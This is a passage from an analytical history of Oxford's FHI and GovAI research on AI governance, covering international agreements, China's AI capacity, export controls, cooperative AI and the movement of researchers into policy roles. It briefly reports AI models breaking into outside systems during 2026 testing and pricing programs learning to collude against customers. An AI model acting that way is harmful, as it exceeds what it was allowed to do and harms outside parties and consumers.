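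There are also some signs of coordination. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and leads the separate International AI Safety Report, which covers many of the same risks as the panel's report. Participants in a discussion described by Tanner and colleagues noticed that categories from the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. So the organizations increasingly describe the dangers in the same way, but they have not agreed on what to do about them.

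The most serious predicted problem is that nobody would be responsible for some of the dangers. Cihon and colleagues listed AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence as problems that international law didn't clearly cover, and it still doesn't. When companies' AI models broke into outside systems during testing in 2026, no worldwide body had the authority to investigate. Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

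A central organization probably would not have closed this gap. The states that lead in AI would have had to give it the power to do so, and they have shown little interest in that. Other governments also have different priorities from FHI's. In consultations before the UN dialogue, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI as the subject most likely to produce real commitments. A universal body founded today would probably concentrate on access and might do little about extreme risks.

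### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to get an agreement on safety through the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the group. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
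- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The choice of forum makes sense because, for extreme risks, an agreement's breadth depends more on which countries sign it than on how many do. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement between only those two countries would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power, compared with about 10% for an agreement among all the other UN members.

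Depth will be harder to get. Bloomberg reported in November that President Trump had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Smaller powers may not push for strict rules either. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that worries about losing access to advanced AI have made them less keen on such rules. The likely result is a set of principles as general as the four guardrails, much like the compromise in Paris in 2015. Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so slow negotiations could also delay domestic rules.

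The guardrail on incidents is the most likely to lead to something more definite. Governments already report AI incidents in different ways, which makes them hard to compare across borders. New York and California have begun to coordinate their definitions. The G20 could adopt a common definition and reporting form without creating an inspectorate or settling the dispute over human rights. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

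## Research on China, state rivalry and cooperation

Any international agreement on extreme risks would depend mostly on the United States and China. GovAI's researchers studied China's goals and progress in AI. They also asked which technologies governments should treat as strategic, whether export controls would work for AI, and whether AI could help rivals cooperate.

### China's AI strategy in 2018

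In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the core AI industry's output by then. Two professors who had advised on the plan described AlphaGo, the Go program that prompted Dafoe to contact Bostrom, as a "Sputnik moment" for China.

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used Chinese documents he had translated himself to dispute four common beliefs. He argued that China's AI planning began before the State Council's plan, since the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier and a 2016 national plan had already ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. He also argued that Beijing did not control everything from the top, and described ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories pursuing their own interests.

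Ding also rejected the belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety. A 2017 book co-written by researchers at the technology company Tencent called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The book shows that a discussion existed, but not that it influenced anyone in power. Ding's figures suggest that Chinese researchers had little contact with the Western debate. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions.

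The fourth belief was that China was winning an AI arms race. To test it, Ding built an AI Potential Index from what he saw as the four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. He estimated each country's share of the world total for every driver, then averaged the four shares.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
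| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; two measures of investment | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

Ding's index put China's AI capability at about half that of the United States. Ding called the index a first estimate, and some of its inputs were unstable. For example, China's share of the world's funding for AI startups jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Using the 2016 figure would lower China's score from 17 to 14.

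The index was most useful for testing other people's claims. An executive at the Chinese company Baidu had argued that China would come out ahead because data mattered most. Ding replied that data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other drivers for the two countries to tie. This slightly understates his case, since if data has weight w and each other driver has weight 1, the scores are equal when 48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w, so w is about 5.2.

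### The gap in late 2026

Ding's pessimism about Chinese hardware has held up well. He wrote that catching up might take a long time, "if it happens at all". Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its main competitor is the American company Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

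In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, worked out how much electricity the computers could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. The center has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range.

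China is short mainly of advanced chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. That is more than 40% of the American capacity, but China has only about a fifth as much computing power as the United States in the largest AI supercomputers.

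Yet Chinese models are close behind. According to Raschka, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The method compares only publicly available models. American companies may have a larger lead in private, while a better Chinese model that is not open-weight would make the public gap smaller.

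No one would have expected such a close contest from Ding's index. China's one advantage in 2018 was data from phone users, which turned out to matter less for language models because they learn largely from text on the internet. Without the data driver, China's score would have been about 16 and America's about 42. But Ding also noted in the report that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms. This helps explain how China can stay close with far less hardware, since copying a method usually takes fewer experiments than discovering it. In January 2025, OpenAI also accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models.

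A three-month lag also does not measure how much each country can do with its models. The country with more chips can serve more users, run more AI agents at once and try more research ideas.

Ding suggested that China might define "winning" differently from the United States, and found that economic growth was China's main immediate motive. Chan (2026) similarly testified to a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

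### What makes a technology strategic

Governments often call a technology strategic without explaining what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition in the form of a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much the asset matters to the economy or the military. An externality exists when companies or branches of the armed forces, left to themselves, would neglect some of the benefits or dangers for the country as a whole. Nationalization here means the extent to which those benefits or dangers fall on one country rather than its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership.

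Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they need no special attention from the top of government. Basic medical research is important and companies invest too little in it, but the results soon help everyone, including rivals.

Ding and Dafoe described three kinds of externality:

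| Logic | The problem | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Early leaders gain advantages that later competitors struggle to overcome | Aircraft engines |
| Infrastructure | Much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for the investment | Railroads |
| Dependency | There are few suppliers or substitutes, so a rival could cut off supplies | Nitrates from Chile, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War |

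The machines that make computer chips show how the dependency and cumulative logics can conflict. They are important because nobody can produce advanced AI chips without them. An American company that sells one to China keeps the revenue but does not bear all of the harm to national security, which falls on one side of the rivalry. The machines are therefore strategic, but the formula does not determine the right policy. American companies had about half of the world market, so the dependency logic favored using that position to deny machines to China. The cumulative logic favored selling as many as possible, because revenue pays for research.

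Suppose an American company earns $10 billion a year selling machines, $3 billion of it in China, and spends 15% of its revenue on research. A ban on sales to China would cut its research budget by $450 million. If a Japanese or Dutch competitor that spends the same share on research took over those sales, its research budget would rise by $450 million. The United States would have weakened its position in the industry without keeping the machines out of China. The ban makes much more sense if Japan and the Netherlands join it.

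Ding and Dafoe thought that dependency got too much attention and that AI was strategic mainly as infrastructure. Like electricity, it could improve many industries, but only after years of investment and reorganization. As a warning, they cited the American military of the 1980s, which recognized that software was important but did not organize itself to use it well. Its weapons systems used 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to impose a common standard, but the services resisted, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on the subject.

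The framework helps officials ask better questions, but they cannot use it to rank technologies because nobody has measured its three factors. Its historical cases are also only illustrations. For example, the United States neglected its dependence on Japanese machine tools, but Japan's economic troubles later removed the danger anyway.

The framework also reflects the viewpoint of one great power competing with another. A safety technique that protected every country equally would score zero on nationalization, however valuable it was. Ding and Dafoe acknowledged that governments might still want to support such techniques for their absolute benefits.

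### States, firms and researchers

A government's ability to act on such advice depends on its control over the people who develop the technology. In her doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) looked for a pattern in the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She describes three phases for each technology: it emerges, companies commercialize it, and then the state, companies and researchers contest control of it.

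The transitions roughly match well-known events. Leung dated the commercial phase of biotechnology from 1980, when the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically modified organisms. She dated the contested phase from 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people and led to stricter laboratory security. In aerospace, state-led development lasted from 1957 to 1991, roughly from Sputnik to the end of the Cold War, and a commercial phase followed in the 1990s.

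Leung thought AI had entered its commercial phase in 2013. She predicted that AI companies would face tighter laws and more pressure to serve national security, that researchers would lose political influence, and that the state would probably gain control through tools such as export controls. The prediction about the state looks accurate in 2026. The US government has greatly expanded its export controls, and the National Security Agency has reportedly asked two AI companies to pause their research on cryptography. The prediction about researchers is harder to judge. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public statement about competitive pressure this year, but that doesn't show that they have political influence.

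The cryptography case also shows that the state does not always get its way. The American government fought through the 1990s to limit exports of strong encryption, then dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Leung's pattern is more useful for predicting whether a government will try to take control than whether it will succeed. It also rests on a small sample of three cases from one country.

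### Export controls

A month after submitting her thesis, Leung argued against relying on export controls, the tool she expected governments to use. The US Commerce Department was then considering new controls on AI exports. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) wrote that such controls work best when a country dominates the supply of something that is easy to stop at a border. Most of AI did not meet these conditions, they argued, because other countries had strong AI industries and anyone could send an algorithm over the internet. Much of the knowledge was also held by researchers themselves, and more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States was foreign. Barring those people from working on controlled technology could drive them to competitors.

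Leung and colleagues also warned of harm to American companies. The US share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, partly, they argued, because the government had put satellites on its list of controlled weapons. This is weak evidence, because the change took effect only in 1999 and so cannot explain most of the decline. They recommended better education, easier immigration for AI researchers, and some cooperation with China on safety and standards.

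They made one exception, for the equipment and expertise needed to make AI chips. Controls there could plausibly work because the United States and a few other democracies still led. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) went further and made controls on chip-making equipment its main recommendation. Flynn was by then at CSET, a research center in Washington.

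American policy followed the exception in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which have the other main equipment makers, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. This reduced the risk that foreign competitors would take the American companies' sales.

The controls have made it harder for China to produce chips. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI estimated that even if the company smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But the controls don't account for all of the gap. When Ding wrote in 2018, China already produced less than 13% of the integrated circuits it used.

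The controls have done less to limit China's use of foreign chips, because a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses to export such chips to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

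The United States has also loosened the controls at times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Leung and colleagues were therefore largely right about both the rule and the exception. Controls have held back Chinese chip-making, but they have not given American companies a long lead in models. The lead might have been even shorter without them, though nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls' effect could also grow as AI companies depend more on running huge numbers of agents.

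### Cooperative AI

Most of this research asked how states might compete. Dafoe also worked on how to make cooperation easier. With colleagues mostly from DeepMind, he wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. It proposed a field of research on building machines that can cooperate with people and with each other, and on tools that help people cooperate. The paper focused on four abilities:

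- Understanding: predicting what others will do and working out what they want and believe.
- Communication: sharing information that others can interpret and have reason to trust.
- Commitment: making promises or threats that others can rely on.
- Institutions: creating rules and systems, such as voting or a shared reputation score, that reward cooperation.

A simple game shows why commitment matters. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to limit or expand their stock of a weapon. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

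| | B limits | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A expands** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains by expanding, whatever the other does, so both expand and get 1. If A promised unconditionally to limit its weapons, B would expand and A would get 0. But if A can bind itself in advance to limit its weapons if B does, and to expand otherwise, B gets 3 by limiting and 1 by expanding, so both countries limit and get 3. Only A has to commit itself, but B must be able to see that the commitment is binding. Software might make this easier, because B could inspect the code that will carry out A's decision.

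A could use the same ability to coerce B. It could instead commit to expand unless B limits its weapons and hands over 1.5 units of its payoff. B would get 1.5 by agreeing and 1 by refusing, so it would agree, and A would get 4.5. If A could also commit to a ruinous attack if B refused, it could leave B worse off than if neither country could make commitments.

Dafoe and his co-authors recognized that a machine that understands what people believe is better able to deceive them, and that a group that cooperates well may do so in ways that harm outsiders. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high in simulated markets without communicating, which benefits sellers and harms customers. Research on cooperation is therefore safest when it also considers people outside the cooperating group. Some abilities, such as checking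 whether a rival is keeping an agreement, also seem harder to abuse than others, such as making threats.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity set up in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a donor, now funds work in the field. In its 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the dangers of many AI systems interacting into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to find a deal that would suit them all. In collusion, systems cooperate when people don't want them to, as the pricing programs did.

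Experiments suggest that how well AI systems cooperate depends partly on who built them. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of a repeated game with the same structure as the weapons example. Google's models exploited opponents that cooperated too readily, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's was the quickest to resume cooperating after an opponent defected. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and playing for points is very different from negotiating for a government. But a country that let an AI system bargain on its behalf would want to know which of these tendencies it had.

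## Advice to governments and staff who moved into policy

FHI's researchers advised governments directly from 2014 onward. Most of their early advice was cautious. They asked officials to take extreme risks seriously and fund research, but proposed few specific rules. People who had worked at FHI and GovAI also took jobs at think tanks and AI companies, and eventually in the British government, where some had far more influence than a witness at a hearing would have.

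### A chapter for the chief scientific adviser

The British government's chief scientific adviser devoted the 2014 annual report to innovation and risk, and outside experts wrote the supporting chapters. In one chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014), both then at Oxford, argued that humanity's own inventions probably threaten its survival more than nature does.

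Beckstead and Ord start from how long humans have lasted, about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or less than 2%. *Homo erectus* lasted about 18,000 centuries. At a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of that is (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000, which Beckstead and Ord also put below 2%. It is actually 2.7%, but the error hardly affects the argument. The natural risk must be low, while new technologies have no such record of safety. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

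The calculation is a good reason to worry less about asteroids, but it isn't about AI in particular. Kennedy's figure was his own impression, and it concerned a war that some people would probably have survived.

Beckstead and Ord had two conflicting pieces of evidence on AI. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Only 29 replied. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, with an 8% chance that the result would be "extremely bad". But in 2009 a panel of about 20 leading researchers had been skeptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems and suggested reassuring the public.

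Beckstead and Ord warned against taking the survey at face value, since AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and most of those surveyed did not reply. They criticized the panel more strongly, because it gave no reasons for its skepticism and included none of the people who were worried. They concluded that the government could not rule out the risk and should include it in horizon scanning, its routine search for future threats. Even someone who thought disaster very unlikely could agree to this modest request.

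They also explained that governments might neglect such risks because everyone, including people not yet born, benefits from preventing a catastrophe, while the costs fall on regulators and particular industries. In the policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues (2014) warned that technological risks can emerge quickly, noting that the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein first wrote to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

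### Bostrom at the United Nations

On 7 October 2015, Bostrom spoke about AI to diplomats at the United Nations in New York. He spoke at a side event that Georgia's diplomatic mission and the UN's crime and justice research institute organized during the 70th General Assembly. Sandberg describes this as an invitation to address the General Assembly, but the talk was not part of the Assembly's own debates.

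### Evidence to the British Parliament

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI research fellow, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016. He told the MPs that the average expert gave AI an even chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of doing so in the 2020s (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

The chair asked what legislators should do now. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was too early to answer the long-term questions definitively and that Parliament should not try. But when Parliament made rules for existing systems, it should check that the rules would still work if the systems became much more capable. For example, a rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis would protect patients much less if the doctor could no longer follow the machine's reasoning.

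He wanted more research on how AI systems reach their decisions. He said it would make sense to delay safety research for most technologies, because it gets easier as the technology gets closer, but that AI was an exception because its effects could be so large. He suggested that letting machines decide to kill might be a "natural bright line" that countries should think hard before crossing, but added that he was not sure. Asked who should write the rules on patient data, he said he did not know the best process. These answers gave the committee little it could turn into law.

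The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that FHI's written evidence proposed regulatory bodies in industry and government, along with a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, companies and ministries. Cotton-Barratt was less ambitious in person. When an MP asked whether Britain needed a council for AI ethics, he thought the council already planned for data science might be enough for now.

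In October 2016 the committee recommended a standing commission on AI, with members from much the same groups. The innovation charity Nesta had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission that February, and other witnesses wanted something similar, so the recommendation can't clearly be credited to FHI. The government instead set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, which was closer to what Cotton-Barratt had said would be enough.

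Bostrom gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence the following year, sharing the opening session with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*). The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, noted that he did not go into the risks of AI in the session, although FHI's written evidence was explicit about them and offered the Lords further help. He was probably the best-known person to have written about those risks, so the session looks like a missed opportunity.

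Bostrom spoke at a meeting of two parliamentary groups, chaired by the astronomer Lord Rees, on how to make AI safe for humans. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists four speakers, including Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath. Bryson spoke just before Bostrom and later posted two points in his talk that she would have corrected had she spoken after him (Bryson, 2018).

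Sandberg names eight FHI researchers who presented to Parliament over the years, though some of them worked on biosecurity. Their requests became more specific. Around 2021, Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* asked for more government expertise in AI and proposed eight new Risk Ownership Units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants (16 to 48 in total). A minister could cost this proposal and accept or refuse it, whereas a request to "include AI in horizon scanning" is much easier to agree to and then forget.

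### Finland and the European Parliament

*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), a report by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, followed a workshop that the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, held with Finland's foreign ministry. FHI took part in the workshop. The report's three main recommendations were that governments agree on rules for research into geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), plan and rehearse for severe engineered pandemics, and build international support for reducing existential risk in general, possibly with a declaration of what people alive today owe to future generations.

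None of the three was specifically about AI. Diplomats in 2017 had more international agreements to build on for the other two technologies, including treaties on biological weapons and the climate.

The UN adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It resembles what Farquhar and colleagues had asked for. Between their request and its adoption, according to Sandberg, Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. But many governments and campaigners also wanted such a declaration.

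Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defense in 2018, according to GovAI's report for that year. Brundage wrote a chapter for the Parliament's foresight unit, in a volume called *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* He argued for "conditional optimism", the view that AI could improve human life enormously if people first dealt with the technical, ethical and political problems.

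### Ding's testimony in Washington

Ding testified on 7 June 2019 before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. GovAI described this in its report for 2019 as testimony to the US Congress, which is slightly imprecise. Congress created the commission to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, and congressional leaders appoint its 12 members, who are not members of Congress. Helen Toner, a GovAI affiliate who had studied China's AI industry in Beijing, testified at the same hearing.

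Ding told the commission that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, for much the same reasons as in his 2018 report. He had read the Chinese sources, and his testimony was useful partly because it was unwelcome to a commission that was set up to look for threats from China and so had some incentive to find them.

### Two consultations and the final texts

A 2019 executive order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, to plan how federal agencies should take part in setting AI standards. When NIST asked for comments, GovAI led a joint response with the Future of Life Institute and centers at Berkeley and Cambridge. Cihon, who did most of GovAI's work on the response, had just argued in a report that international standards could spread safe practices among AI developers.

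NIST published its plan that August. It recommended better coordination between agencies, research on how to measure whether AI is trustworthy, partnerships with companies and universities, and more work with other countries on standards. Cihon would have welcomed the research and the international work. But NIST presented international engagement as serving American economic and security interests, while Cihon was more interested in trust between rivals. The plan also did not address fundamental research inside AI labs, which he had identified as a gap in existing standards. The plan does not show whether the joint response changed it, since trustworthy AI was already a theme of the executive order.

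The second consultation was on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020. Stefan Torges and Anderljung led GovAI's submission. According to GovAI's summary, the submission focused on the "ecosystem of trust", the Commission's name for its proposed regulation, and on related international efforts. GovAI thought these measures could reduce the risks to Europeans' safety and rights. In the summary, GovAI used the Commission's terms and did not mention superintelligence.

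The table compares the White Paper with the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Subject | White Paper, 2020 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems face strict rules | Those with a risky use in a risky sector, with some exceptions | Listed uses, such as hiring, and safety parts of regulated products |
| What developers of those systems must do | Meet requirements on data, records, information, accuracy and human oversight | Much the same, plus a system for managing risk |
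| Checks before sale | An assessment of whether the system meets the rules | Kept, but developers can carry out most of these assessments themselves |
| Banned uses | None proposed | Several, including some kinds of social scoring |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Separate duties, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk |

Most of what GovAI supported survived, but the Commission had proposed it before GovAI commented. The Commission also received about 1,200 contributions. The rules on general-purpose models, which are closest to GovAI's main concerns, came later, as lawmakers reacted to a new generation of AI systems.

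GovAI's clearest contribution to those rules came through Anderljung. In 2020 he sent the Commission one of about 1,200 submissions. Five years later, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he served as a vice-chair in drafting the code of practice that explains how companies can meet their duties for models with systemic risk.

### The fellowship

GovAI started its fellowship in 2019 to bring new people into the field. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications and hosted 81 fellows in London and Washington for three months each. That is about 222 applications per place, compared with at least 50 in the first year, when there were five places.

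GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Recent fellows have joined organizations including the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 60% figure doesn't show how much the fellowship achieved, because a program that can choose one applicant in 222 will pick people who might well have found such jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test.

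GovAI also lends some of its year-long visiting researchers to governments. In 2025, some worked at Britain's technology ministry and at the OECD. FHI had done the same with several of its junior researchers.

### Where the early staff went

The people who worked with GovAI before 2021 mostly moved to a few organizations. One was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI.

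| Person | Work with FHI or GovAI | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Led the Malicious Use report | OpenAI, 2018 to 2024 |
| Zwetsloot | Co-wrote the article on structural risk | CSET, then the Horizon Institute for Public Service |
| Toner | Affiliate working on China | CSET; OpenAI's board, 2021 to 2023 |
| Flynn | Founding assistant director | CSET; ran for Congress in 2022 |
| O'Keefe | Led the Windfall Clause report | OpenAI, by 2020 |
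| Dafoe | Director | DeepMind, from 2021 |
| Shevlane | Studied publication norms | DeepMind |
| Leung | Researcher and project manager | OpenAI, then the UK's AI Security Institute |

According to Sandberg, FHI lost its lead researchers and most of its junior ones because of Oxford's freeze on hiring and fundraising. Some of them would presumably have stayed if the university had made it easier, so not all of the moves into policy were part of a plan to place people in influential jobs.

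Leung has gone furthest in government. In November 2025 GovAI described her as the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, which Britain founded in 2023 to test advanced AI. Garfinkel stayed at GovAI, where John Halstead, who co-wrote the 2017 report on diplomacy, took over the team working on threats from advanced AI.

The AI Security Institute's work would have seemed strange to the MPs who asked about *Terminator* in 2016. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI and that it warranted close attention. He said the institute's role was to build up evidence on such risks for the government. Beckstead and Ord had requested something close to this 11 years earlier, and the institute now has the staff and access to models to do it. FHI alumni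 helped to build the institute, but the government decided to create it after the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from many leading scientists.

### Advice or people

On this record, FHI influenced policy more through staff who moved into policy jobs than through its formal submissions. The submissions usually arrived among hundreds of others, and officials could ignore them. An adviser inside government is there when an unexpected decision comes up, knows what the minister can do, and can try again if the first proposal fails. Dafoe had predicted something like this in 2020, when he argued that most of the value of governance research lay in the expertise it built.

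But a person who joins an organization also takes on its interests and rules. When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said he wanted more freedom to publish and that it was hard to be impartial about an organization from inside it. People can also lose formal power quickly. In November 2023, Toner and three other OpenAI directors removed Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

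Influence through people is also harder for outsiders to check, because what an adviser tells a prime minister is normally private, while anyone can read Cotton-Barratt's evidence and disagree with it. The two kinds of influence are connected, though, since Leung, Ding and Anderljung all built their reputations on published work.

### One funder's network

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that a network backed by Open Philanthropy had placed AI advisers across Washington. The article's main example was the Horizon Institute, which Zwetsloot ran. Horizon got much of its money from Open Philanthropy and paid the salaries of fellows who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics objected that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from harm AI was already doing. They also suspected that strict licensing of advanced AI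 would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI, to which it had given a grant, and Anthropic, in which its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested.

A second article that December was about RAND, a large research organization that Matheny had led since 2022. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped and said that sharing expertise with policymakers was part of its purpose.

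Horizon replies that it takes no positions on policy, and that the offices that host its fellows choose them and direct their work. Its defenders add that Congress has few technical staff of its own, and that other foundations and scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships for decades. GovAI similarly says in its 2025 report that government bodies are usually short of expertise. Without the fellows, many offices would rely more on company lobbyists.

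This is a good answer to the charge that the funder gives the fellows orders, for which there is little evidence, but a weaker answer to the worry about selection. Suppose 100 people apply for ten places, and 30 of them think extreme risks should come first. If the program picks at random, it will send three such people to Congress on average. If it prefers people who share its funder's priorities, it could send ten, without anyone telling them what to say. Horizon may not choose its fellows this way, but it is fair to ask, because Open Philanthropy openly counted shared values in FHI's favor in 2017.

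The suspicion that the network serves AI companies has less support. Toner voted to remove the head of one, and many people in the network support safety tests and reporting duties that cost the leading companies money. They also do not all agree about the risks, as Garfinkel's doubts show.

The criticism also applies to GovAI, which is still funded by Open Philanthropy (since renamed) and lends researchers to governments. GovAI names its main funders in its annual report, so readers can judge for themselves. Official disclosure rules often require less. The US House of Representatives, for example, requires outside witnesses to declare relevant money from the American and foreign governments, but not from private foundations.

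## Reception in political science and AI ethics

The Oxford researchers wrote mainly for people who already worried about advanced AI. Political scientists later used some of their findings while asking different questions, and many scholars of AI ethics objected to the Oxford researchers' priorities. AI ethics here means research, usually on existing systems, into whether AI systems treat people fairly and who is responsible for the harm they cause.

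### Where the research appeared

Of the 17 reports and academic publications that GovAI listed for 2020, 13 were about AI. Six of those came out at one conference, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). One went to the political science journal *Security Studies*, one to *Nature Machine Intelligence* and one into an academic book. The other four were reports, working papers or preprints. The pattern is similar for the main works of the whole period:

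| Where it appeared | Works |
|---|---|
| Journals of political science and strategy | Garfinkel and Dafoe on attack and defense (*Journal of Strategic Studies*); Ding and Dafoe on strategic assets (*Security Studies*) |
| *Global Policy*, a policy journal | Bostrom on openness and on the vulnerable world; Cihon, Maas and Kemp on fragmentation |
| AIES conference | Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing research; Cihon, Maas and Kemp on centralization; short papers on the Windfall Clause and the American survey |
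| Institute reports | Dafoe's research agenda; the Malicious Use report; Ding on China; Cihon on standards; the full survey and Windfall Clause reports |

Dafoe published in leading political science journals, but on subjects other than AI. The 2020 list includes papers he co-wrote on women's suffrage and peace for *International Organization*, on threats and assurances for the *Journal of Politics*, and on provocation between states for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Counting all his articles as AI governance research would greatly overstate how much of that research had reached political science.

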